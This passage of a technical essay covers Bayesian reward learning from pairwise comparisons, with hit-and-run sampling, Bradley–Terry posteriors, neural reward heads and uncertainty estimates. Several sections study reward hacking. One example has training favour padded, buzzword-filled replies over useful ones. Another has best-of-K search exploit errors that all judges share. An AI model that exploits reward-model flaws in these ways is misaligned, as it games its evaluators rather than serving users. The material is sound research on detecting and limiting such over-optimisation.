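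Allowing for wrong answers reduces the information gained from a batch of questions. If ten questions each halve the region independently, keeping only the weights that match all ten answers leaves 1/1,024 of it, a gain of 10 bits. Allowing one mistake leaves 11 times as much of the region and reduces the gain to 6.5 bits, while allowing two leaves 56 times as much and reduces it to 4.2 bits.

Xie and colleagues tested the method in simulated control tasks with neural rewards. A program answered the comparisons using the true reward, and they flipped a share of its answers. The baseline learned its reward with the Bradley–Terry approach used in PEBBLE, an earlier system.

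| Task | Baseline, no errors | Voting, no errors | Baseline, 30% wrong | Voting, 30% wrong | Planning with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | 143 | 138 | 43 | 111 | 149 |
| Walking | 444 | 459 | 277 | 417 | 473 |
| Standing up | 107 | 135 | 69 | 107 | 210 |

The gains at 30 per cent are large, but each figure averages only five runs. The test also favoured the method, because γ was set equal to the true error rate. In a separate walking test with 20 per cent of answers wrong, setting γ to 30 per cent did little harm, but setting it to zero gave much worse results. Overestimating the error rate is therefore safer than underestimating it, though it requires more questions.

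The main drawback for uniform sampling is that the region may not be convex. If the robot's three cyclic answers form one batch with one mistake allowed, three of the six triangles in the simplex remain. They alternate around the centre and touch only there. A hit-and-run walk that moves only within its current segment of each line would never leave its triangle. A walk that samples from all the segments on the line could cross to another triangle, but the proofs of rapid mixing need a convex region. Xie and colleagues optimise 16 networks from different starting points instead of sampling uniformly.

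### A posterior instead of a polytope

The Bradley–Terry model, by contrast, excludes no weights. If p(w) is the prior and β is the person's sensitivity to differences in reward, the posterior density is

p(w | answers) ∝ p(w) · Π σ(β w·dₖ)

where the product runs over the answers and each dₖ points towards the behaviour that the person preferred. A lead of 0.1 produces the stated answer 52.5 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 73 per cent of the time at β = 10. With a uniform prior on the simplex and the owner's two original answers, the choice of β changes the verdict on the policies.

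| Sensitivity β | Chance of the stated answer at a lead of 0.1 | Chance that A beats B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 17% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 22% |
| 10 | 73% | 53% |
| No noise | 100% | 60% |

At β = 0 the answers carry no information, so A gets 17 per cent, its share of the whole simplex. At β = 1 two answers hardly change that figure. The 60 per cent from the polytope therefore depends as much on the owner's reliability as on their answers.

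Hit-and-run can sample this posterior because it is log-concave, which, as Zhang defines it, means that minus the logarithm of the density is convex. The proof takes two derivatives. The logarithm of σ(x) is −log(1 + e⁻ˣ), and its second derivative is

−eˣ / (1 + eˣ)²

which is always negative, a fact that *Perfect Sampling from Pairwise Comparisons* (2022) also uses. Each factor's logarithm is therefore concave in w·dₖ, and hence in w, and a sum of concave functions is concave. A uniform prior on a convex set only adds a constant inside the set. A Dirichlet prior also keeps the posterior log-concave if every α is at least 1.

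The walk picks a random direction u as before, but only the normalisation and the condition that no weight is negative now limit the line. With the slacks sₖ and rates rₖ computed as before, the density at w + tu is proportional to

Π σ(β(sₖ + t rₖ))

and the walk draws t in proportion to it. One way is to find the highest point of this one-dimensional curve, propose uniform values of t, and accept each with a probability equal to its height divided by the maximum. This takes function values and no gradients, an advantage that *Mean Estimation from Coarse Data* (2026) points out.

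The earlier symmetry argument needs one change. *Quantum Speedups of Optimizing Approximately Convex Functions* (2022) gives the density of a move from w to v, for a target density f in m dimensions, as

p(w → v) = 2 f(v) / (S · F · |v − w|^(m−1))

where F is the integral of f along the chord and replaces the chord's length. Multiplying by f(w) gives an expression that stays the same when w and v trade places, so f is stationary. Chen and Eldan cite a proof that hit-and-run mixes rapidly for every log-concave distribution.

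When the robot's walk is at the centroid and moves in the direction (1, −1, 0), t ranges from −1/6 to 1/6 with hard constraints and from −11/18 to 5/18 with the factors σ(βx) instead. About 24 per cent of jumps at β = 10, and about 3 per cent at β = 100, land outside the old range, on weights that contradict an answer. As β grows, σ(βx) approaches 1 for positive x and 0 for negative x, so the product approaches 1 inside the polytope and 0 outside it. The uniform distribution on the polytope is therefore the noiseless limit of the posterior, provided the polytope has an interior. If the answers contradict one another, the posterior instead concentrates on the weights with the least total slack, because −log σ(βx)/β approaches max(0, −x).

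Someone has to choose β or infer it. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) put a prior on 1/β and sample it together with weights that sum to 1. They use the posterior mean to blend 16 to 29 specialised language models into one that suits a given user. When they simulated answers from their own model and prior, their 90 per cent intervals for the weights, scaled by the inferred noise level, contained the true values 88.9 per cent of the time after 10 comparisons. This confirms the computation, but simulated answers cannot show whether people behave like the model.

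In their main experiments, Shen and colleagues used language models to play the users and kept only answers that stayed the same when the two options were swapped. This filter removes much of the noise that a posterior is meant to handle. The posterior mean varied less between sets of answers than the maximum-likelihood estimate did, but the simulated users often preferred the output from the latter. Shen and colleagues also rescale every dₖ so that its largest absolute entry is 1. Under their model, a subtle difference and a glaring one in the same direction are therefore equally easy to judge.

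### When the noise depends on the question

A single β assumes that two pairs with the same lead are equally hard to judge. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, lets both the sensitivity and a default tendency vary with the question z:

log-odds of an answer = η_z + β_z · (lead in reward)

People may split evenly because two options are almost equally good, or because an important difference is hard to notice, such as an error in a fluent reply. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases using comparisons alone, however many they collect.

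In Xing's example, options X, Y and Z have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The log-odds are ε for X over Y, ε for X over Z and 5ε for Y over Z, where ε is small, so a majority answers each question correctly. But the Bradley–Terry fit ranks Y first, with a score of 10ε/3 to X's 8ε/3. Half-spaces built from the majority answers would keep the correct order, since they use only the sign of each preference. This is an advantage of hard constraints, but it requires asking each question often enough to find the majority. By Xing's bound, telling a lead of 0.1 from a lead of −0.1 with at most a 5 per cent chance of error takes at least 325 answers at a sensitivity of 1, and at least 4 at a sensitivity of 10.

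The model can be tested because any set of scores makes the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of options. Xing applied this test to 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two language models. The cyclic part made up 4.2 per cent of the variation, against 2.5 per cent expected from chance (p = 0.008). The best set of scores lost about 0.003 bits per vote, so the model is only slightly wrong here. Xing adds that pooling many people and prompts can itself produce cycles.

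Errors can also lean in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets in which people rated language models' behaviour. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. If those raters had only added random noise, removing them would probably have reversed fewer verdicts, mostly where the vote was close.

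Some inconsistency may come from the format of the question. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person with several priorities that can't be traded off at a fixed rate, such as saving as many people as possible and saving one's mother. This person may answer arbitrarily when forced to choose. In the paper's simulations, adding an "undecided" option considerably reduced the number of questions needed. A polytope can include an "undecided" answer as a band, −δ ≤ w·d ≤ δ, but this treats a painful conflict as a near-tie.

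Other priorities concern a whole policy rather than a single case. An owner who wants the robot's harm spread evenly across the city's districts cannot express this by comparing two deliveries, and their answers may look inconsistent when they are not.

### Several people

People often disagree, even when they are experts. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4 per cent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 per cent of the pairs. The experts agreed more often on law and science than on the arts and daily life. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each chatbot reply, and all five agreed about a quarter of the time.

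Much of this disagreement may reflect hesitation rather than a difference in values. Five people judged 120 pairs of answers for *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), and in 63 per cent of their disagreements one person saw a tie where another had a preference. When both had a preference, they agreed well.

Where people's values do differ, there may be no single region to sample. Suppose the robot has three owners. One ranks the features harm, time, energy; another time, energy, harm; and the third energy, harm, time. Each owner is consistent and has a triangle of feasible weights. But two owners put harm above time, two put time above energy, and two put energy above harm, so the majority answers form the same cycle as before. A Bradley–Terry fit to the pooled answers gives all three features equal weight, which matches none of the owners' rankings. The region that batch voting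 kept is the union of the three owners' triangles, so the answers it counts as mistakes here are other owners' preferences.

If each person answers only one question, the data cannot reveal this, because the three owners' pooled answers look just like those of one unreliable owner who gives each answer two thirds of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports more generally that comparisons of two options cannot identify the mix of preferences in a group, and that rankings of three or more are necessary. A designer who records who gave each answer can sample a separate region for each person, but each person then has to answer enough questions to narrow their own region.

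Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace scores with a model of the chance that a random person prefers one response to another. They look for a policy that no rival beats more than half of the time, and such a policy may have to be random. In their example with three almost equally common types of people, it gives each of three responses a chance of about one third, whereas optimizing a reward model always produces a single response, and which one it is changes when the mix of people shifts slightly.

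All three of the robot's owners prefer C to B, and the two who put energy above harm prefer C to A whatever their exact weights. C therefore wins the votes against both A and B, so the owners do not need a random policy.

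## Neural reward models and the limits of linear constraints

A designer could list the delivery robot's three features by hand, but nobody can list everything that affects the quality of a chatbot's replies, which depends on accuracy, tone, length and much else. Developers therefore use a neural reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. It usually consists of a language model (the body), which turns the text into a few thousand internal features, and a final linear layer (the reward head), which computes the score from those features. Whether comparisons still define a polytope depends on which parts the developer trains.

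### Frozen features

Suppose the developer freezes the body and trains only the head. Let h(x, y) be the features for prompt x and response y, and let w be the head's weights, so that the score is w·h(x, y). If a person prefers response y⁺ to response y⁻, then

w·(h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)) ≥ 0

The bracket contains known numbers, so this is the same kind of half-space as the robot's, in more dimensions. A constant added to every score cancels out, as does anything that depends only on the prompt. If the answers contain no errors and each weight has an upper and a lower limit, the weights that fit form a polytope, with no approximation involved. (The simplex is unsuitable here, because internal features may need negative weights.)

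*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) defines the set of weights that order every pair in a dataset correctly, and uses it to decide which pairs people should label. It uses confidence intervals instead of sampled weights. A pair needs no more labels if the interval for its difference in reward lies wholly above zero, however wide the interval is, but the order is still uncertain if the interval contains zero, even if it is narrow.

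Even when the body is frozen, comparisons give linear constraints on the head's weights only if the head is linear. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, includes a design with nonlinear heads. It puts 20 small networks, each with two layers of 128 units, on a frozen body.

A linear head may reduce accuracy only slightly. Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, compared a linear reward on text embeddings (vectors that summarise a text) with a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 on Anthropic-HH, a public set of comparisons between chatbot replies. The linear reward scored the preferred reply higher in 66 per cent of test pairs, and GPT-2 in 62 per cent. But GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the linear reward by default uses embeddings from a newer model, so the test does not separate the effect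 of linearity from that of feature quality.

*RewardUQ* provides better evidence about the features. Its designs with a frozen body improved a lot when the body came from Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models already fine-tuned on about 26 million comparisons. When the body was a general-purpose language model, they did worse than designs that also train the body.

### Training every parameter

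A common way to fine-tune a language model, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keeps each of the network's weight matrices and adds to it the product of two thin trained matrices. In the smallest possible case, the network has one frozen weight, say −1/4, and the adapter adds the product of two trained numbers, a and b. If a person prefers the response with one more unit of the feature, the constraint is

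−1/4 + ab ≥ 0, or ab ≥ 1/4

Therefore, a and b must have the same sign. The feasible set has two separate pieces with curved edges, and each point (a, b) in one piece gives the same reward as (−a, −b) in the other.

Let a and b range from −2 to 2, and suppose hit-and-run is at (1, 1) and picks the direction (1, 1). Followed toward the origin, the chord leaves the feasible set at (0.5, 0.5), re-enters it at (−0.5, −0.5) and continues to (−2, −2). As with the batch votes, a walk confined to its current segment never reaches the other piece, and the proofs of fast mixing do not apply. Finding where the chord exits the set also takes more computation than with a linear head, which needs only one ratio per comparison. Here, the whole network must be run again on all the responses for each trial point on the line.

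Averaging the parameters also fails. The centroid of the two pieces is (0, 0), and with the frozen weight still at −1/4, the model gets the person's answer wrong there. A designer can still average the scores that different parameters give. Larger networks have far more twins, because swapping two hidden units together with their connections leaves the output unchanged. A single layer of 128 units has 128! orderings, about 4 × 10²¹⁵.

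Even a uniform draw of (a, b) is not uniform over rewards. Before any comparison, the product ab ranges from −4 to 4, but in a third of the draws it lies between −0.4 and 0.4. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) has the same kind of product without LoRA, because it treats both the final layer's weights and their input features as random.

### A linear approximation around one solution

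The Laplace approximation recovers linear constraints near a single solution. The developer trains the model to find the most probable parameters, θ̂, and then treats the score as linear around them:

r(θ) ≈ r(θ̂) + g·(θ − θ̂)

where g lists how fast the score changes with each parameter. Each comparison is again a linear inequality in θ, although its boundary need not pass through the origin. Around (1, 1) in the LoRA example, the constraint becomes a + b ≥ 5/4. This half-plane wrongly includes (2, 0), wrongly excludes (0.55, 0.55) and misses the negative piece altogether.

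In practice developers combine the approximation with the Bradley–Terry model and describe the uncertainty by a Gaussian distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹, where

H = Σ σ′(r⁺ − r⁻) · (g⁺ − g⁻)(g⁺ − g⁻)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the comparisons, σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve, and λ is the strength of a prior that keeps the parameters small. For a linear head, g is the feature vector h, so the linear formula is exact and only the Gaussian shape is an approximation. The standard deviation of a response's score is then √(hᵀH⁻¹h).

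For the delivery robot with λ = 1, the most probable weights are (0.40, 0, −0.40). Policy A leads policy B by 1.20, with a standard deviation of 2.25, so the probability that A is better is 70 per cent. On the simplex, with the same noise model and a sensitivity of 1, it was 22 per cent. Most of the gap comes from the prior. The Gaussian prior, centred on zero, allows negative weights, which are necessary for internal features. A negative energy weight favours A because A saves less energy than B. Before the owner answered any questions, the probability that A was better was 50 per cent under this prior, compared with 17 per cent on the simplex.

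*RewardUQ* follows an earlier method in leaving out the factors σ′, because they change whenever the weights do. Each factor is at most 1/4, so in directions that many comparisons cover, leaving them out at least halves the standard deviation. For the robot, omitting the factors raises A's chance from 70 to 74 per cent.

The approximation also works for a LoRA adapter, which has far fewer parameters than the whole network. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes work that applies it to adapters. The paper also describes reward models that use such uncertainty to limit over-optimisation when a program picks the best of several responses.

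### Four thousand weights

Even where the polytope is exact, its size makes sampling slow. Each step takes about 250 million multiplications for a head with 4,096 weights and the roughly 62,000 training comparisons in UltraFeedback, the dataset on which *RewardUQ* tuned its methods. Under the (n − 1)³ rule, each kept draw needs about 7 × 10¹⁰ steps, which would take 55 years on the machine assumed earlier, or two days on hardware ten thousand times faster.

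The rule may be far too conservative at this size. Nobody has shown that the m² bound for a rounded region and a warm start holds with a constant of 1, but if it did, the faster hardware would take about 43 seconds per draw, or under five days for 9,200 draws.

The number of comparisons causes a separate difficulty. By Cover's count, a linear reward with 4,096 unrestricted weights has an even chance of fitting 8,192 answers chosen by coin toss, so finding weights that fit a few thousand comparisons proves nothing about the person or the features. With 62,000 comparisons, an error rate of 5 per cent would almost certainly leave no weights that fit every answer. Gao and Yang's linear reward has an accuracy of 66 per cent, which suggests that real answers are far from fitting a single set of weights. For datasets of this size, the designer has to sample the Bradley–Terry posterior instead of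 a polytope, and hit-and-run can still do this for a linear head.

### Concerns that the features omit

Suppose the robot's owner also cares about noise, which is not on the feature list. Their true weights are 0.5 for harm avoided, 0.3 for time saved, 0.2 for quiet and 0 for energy saved. In every delivery the owner has compared, each unit of energy saved also made the robot one unit quieter. The owner therefore answers exactly as someone would with weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) on harm, time and energy. More comparisons of this kind shrink the feasible region towards that point, where B scores 0.2 higher than A.

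The owner then fits new motors that make A and B equally quiet. A is now better by 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, but nearly every draw gives B the higher reward. Comparing the samples doesn't reveal the error, because they can differ only in the weights of features on the list. If noise had varied independently of energy, some of the owner's answers might have contradicted one another, and the designer might have noticed that something was missing.

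A neural body has thousands of features, so it is less likely to leave out a concern entirely, but it can still encode one in a form that no weighted sum of the features captures. For example, a joke may be welcome in a casual conversation but not in a medical one. If one feature measures humour and another measures seriousness, the reward depends on their product, and a linear head has no weight for that product.

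### Errors that every draw shares

A body trained on human comparisons can also learn the raters' mistakes. If the raters tended to prefer long replies, a feature that seems to measure thoroughness may actually measure length. Every draw of the head uses that feature. Some draws may give it little weight, but most will not if the raters favored length throughout the comparisons.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate shared errors from individual ones. They model the score from judge j, which can be a reward model or a language model asked to grade, as

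true quality + c + uⱼ

where c is an error common to all judges and uⱼ is the judge's own. If the individual errors are independent and equally large, averaging J judges leaves an error with variance

Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Disagreement among the judges depends only on their individual errors, the u terms. Afrin and Shihab prove that c, the error the judges share, cannot be determined from the scores alone, because adding any function of the response to the true quality and subtracting it from c leaves every score the same. The proof also applies to 10,000 draws from one reward head. More draws reduce the error from the u terms but do not change c.

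In Afrin and Shihab's test of several model families, a panel of four judges was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. This corresponds to an average correlation of 0.56 between the judges' errors, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than 1.8. The panel may actually be somewhat better than this, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned model, and they show that noise in that model looks exactly like an error that all the judges share.

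Earlier studies of ensembles support this. According to Afrin and Shihab, Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues both found in 2023 that averaging several reward models often reduces over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles work better when their members differ before reward-model training begins, and that optimisation could still exploit failures common to every member. An ensemble whose members share their pretraining therefore misses some errors. Draws from a single head have even more in common, since they share the entire body.

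Searching for high scores makes these errors matter more. If a program generates K responses and keeps the one with the highest average score, Afrin and Shihab bound the expected overstatement of its quality by

√(2v · ln K)

where v is the variance of the averaged error (for errors with thin tails, and leaving aside offsets that affect all responses to a prompt equally). With K = 32, the bound is 2.6 standard deviations of a single judge's error for one judge and 1.3 for four independent judges. For four judges worth 1.5, it is 2.1.

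They also ran every possible panel of five judges on 320 school mathematics problems, with 32 candidate answers to each. On the 120 problems kept for testing, the full panel picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 5.8), and it overstated the quality of its choice by less. No alternative to the plain average, such as taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, was reliably better at picking correct answers. The program that wrote the candidates solved only 3 per cent of the problems, so the test could have missed modest differences.

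### When people judge by regret

Everything so far assumes that people prefer the behaviour with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues have proposed that people instead judge a clip of behaviour by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best that was possible. In a world without chance, the regret of a clip is

V(start) − [w·Φ + V(end)]

where Φ is the clip's own feature totals and V(s) is the most reward that the robot could still earn from state s. A clip that ends in a good position can therefore beat one that has earned more so far.

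The value V(s) is the largest of many weighted sums, one for each way of continuing, so the comparison is no longer linear in w. Suppose the robot's owner sees two clips with the same start. In clip 2 the delivery is complete. In clip 1 the robot has reached a junction, from which it can continue carefully or economically. Compared with clip 2, the careful route would give a total difference of (1, −1, −3), and the economical route (−1, 0, 2). If the owner prefers clip 1, either route could be the reason:

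max(w₁ − w₂ − 3w₃, −w₁ + 2w₃) ≥ 0

In the robot's triangle, the careful route satisfies this condition on half of the area, and the economical route satisfies it on a separate tenth at the opposite end. The feasible set is therefore two disconnected polygons that together cover 60 per cent of the triangle, even though the features are known and the reward is linear. A designer who assumed summed reward would have drawn a single half-space from the clips' features alone.

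The two accounts agree when both clips start in the same state and run to the end, because V(start) is then the same for both and V(end) is zero. Most comparisons of language models meet these conditions, since people compare two complete replies to one prompt. The accounts can differ when people judge a single turn of a conversation or one step of a long argument, because the benefit of a good turn or step may come later.

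### Beyond the tested outputs

Training a language model against a reward model changes the text that the reward model has to score. With a linear head, the spread of scores across draws of the weights can reveal some of the responses that the model may score wrongly. If a response's features point in a direction that no comparison covered, the standard deviation √(hᵀH⁻¹h) is large and the scores vary widely. But if the body gives a strange response the features of an ordinary good one, every draw gives it a high score, and the spread doesn't reveal the problem.

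*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with GRPO, a training method that samples a group of responses to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The prompt asks for a brief, practical tip. A concise, useful answer scores 8, while a long one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20 and raises the average of the four responses to 9. GRPO subtracts this average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The useful answer gets −0.15 and the padded one +1.66, so training pushes the model towards padding.

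Their remedy has the reward model predict several quantiles of a response's score. Using held-out examples, they choose intervals that contain the true score about 90 per cent of the time, and they treat a wide interval as a sign of noise. Each response's influence on training is then multiplied by

s² / (s² + nᵢ²)

where s² is the estimated variance of true quality in the group and nᵢ² is the noise variance of response i. The coverage guarantee holds only if new responses resemble the held-out ones, and optimisation is what makes them stop doing so. Pan and colleagues name this as a limitation.

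On the half of the test responses with the narrowest intervals, the reward model explained 54.3 per cent of the variation in scores on one dataset, compared with 52.7 per cent for the best alternative. On two other datasets, it explained 79.4 per cent compared with 77.0 per cent, and 98.5 per cent compared with 95.5 per cent. The paper's abstract also mentions less reward hacking, but the experiments only test score prediction on fixed data, with reinforcement learning left to future work.

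### Measuring and using the uncertainty

*RewardUQ* tested four designs under common conditions, with bodies of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

| Design | What the developer trains | Source of the spread | Linear constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear head | One linear head on a frozen body | Laplace formula | Yes |
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks on a frozen body | Different starting weights | No |
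| Ensemble of adapters | 8 LoRA adapters, each with a linear head | Different starting weights | No |
| Dropout | The language model itself | 20 random patterns of switched-off features | No |

*RewardUQ* gives each design a score that rises with confident correct answers and falls with confident mistakes. The Bayesian linear head scored best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The choice and size of the body mattered more than the design. Larger bodies brought diminishing gains, which *RewardUQ* attributes to greater overconfidence. The study did not train any language model against these rewards, so it can't show which design best prevents reward hacking.

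*RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident if the intervals for the two responses' scores do not overlap. This ignores that both scores depend on the same weights. The robot's policy C always scores between 0.033 and 0.1 higher than B, but B's total may vary by far more than that across the triangle. The two intervals would then overlap, and the preference for C would count as unconfident even though it is certain. Computing one interval from the difference between the two scores in each draw avoids this mistake. Taking the difference also removes the arbitrary constant in each network's scores, which *RewardUQ* controls with a penalty during training.

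Once developers have a distribution over rewards, they usually lower the score where it is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several such rules from one formula. Standard training maximises the reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. Hahami and colleagues imagine an adversary who may replace the distribution p of a response's reward with a worse one, Q, but has to pay β times the divergence of Q from p. The adversary's best choice is proportional to p(r)·e^(−r/β), and the resulting effective reward is

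−β · ln E[e^(−r/β)]

If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², this equals

μ − σ²/(2β)

As β grows, the effective reward approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, it approaches the lowest reward that p allows, which for an ensemble is the lowest member's score. Coste and colleagues tested both the mean and the minimum, along with a variance penalty whose size they had to tune. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that they use the same β for the adversary and for training for convenience. They also show that averaging over the uncertainty in a standard Bayesian way gives μ + σ²/(2β), which favours uncertain responses, so pessimism is a decision about risk that does not follow from uncertainty alone.

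The Gaussian formula, applied to the robot's leads over B, ranks A above C when β is above 1.17 and C above A when it is below. The exact formula puts the switch at 1.14, so the triangle's non-Gaussian shape hardly matters there. The shape does matter for a very cautious owner, because when β is below 0.075, the Gaussian formula gives A an effective lead of less than −2/3, which is lower than its lead under any weights in the region.

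The paper has no experiments, but Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan tested a related rule in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025). They trained ten reward models from Gemma-2B with identical data and settings, and the ten gave widely varying scores to the same response. They then trained 80 copies of GPT-2 in the usual way and 80 with a stronger pull towards the original model wherever the ten reward models disagreed. A larger reward model scored 29 per cent of the first group below the original, compared with 5 per cent of the second. The two groups' average scores did not differ significantly.

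This is good evidence that disagreement can make training less erratic. The judge was also a reward model, however, so it remains unclear whether the cautious copies avoid errors that all the reward models share. The theory behind the rule also assumes that errors on different responses are independent, but with a linear head, the errors on two responses with features h and h′ have covariance hᵀH⁻¹h′. A policy that moves towards many similar responses therefore accumulates the same error. A set of draws includes this covariance automatically.

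### Hit-and-run on a reward head

No one appears to have published a case of hit-and-run on a language model's reward head. The closest is Bayesian REX, which runs a Metropolis walk over 64 weights on frozen Atari features. Still, the mathematics of a linear head is enough to work out what hit-and-run would add to an ensemble.

One gain is precision. Hahami and colleagues note that the variance estimated from K ensemble members has a relative error of √(2/(K − 1)), which is about 71 per cent for five members. With 9,200 independent draws, the error is 1.5 per cent. Percentiles benefit even more, because five members give almost no information about the worst 5 per cent.

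Hit-and-run would also make the prior explicit. If developers train several linear heads on the same comparisons with the same penalty on large weights, the loss has a single minimum. Heads that reach it are identical wherever they started, so their agreement doesn't measure uncertainty. Without the penalty, plain gradient descent moves the weights only in directions that some comparison covers. In all other directions each head keeps its random starting weights, so the ensemble's spread there is the spread of the initialisation. *RewardUQ* deliberately preserves this spread by penalising movement away from its small networks' starting weights. With hit-and-run, the designer would have to choose the distribution in those directions explicitly and could test others.

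The members of an ensemble with different bodies can disagree about the features, an advantage that sampling more heads on one body cannot provide. The variance of a score is the sum of the average variance within each body and the variance between the bodies' average scores. Sampling heads on one body measures only the variance within that body. Five bodies with a thousand sampled heads each would measure both parts, though the second only roughly, and would not reveal an error common to all five. Using disagreement to choose what people should label has also had mixed results. According to Afrin and Shihab, Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that choosing comparisons by an ensemble's disagreement did no better than choosing them at random, and that the estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the actual error.

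If comparisons far outnumber weights, the posterior is usually close to Gaussian, and the Laplace formula gives nearly the same result as hit-and-run with much less computation. Hit-and-run is more promising when the head is small and there are few comparisons. Gao and Yang assume that people share one set of features and differ in their weights, and their method reduces each embedding to 20 numbers. For one user with 300 comparisons and a head of that size, 9,200 nearly independent draws would take under a minute on the slower machine. The developer could then see which of that user's preferences the comparisons have determined, if the 20 numbers retain what the user cares about.
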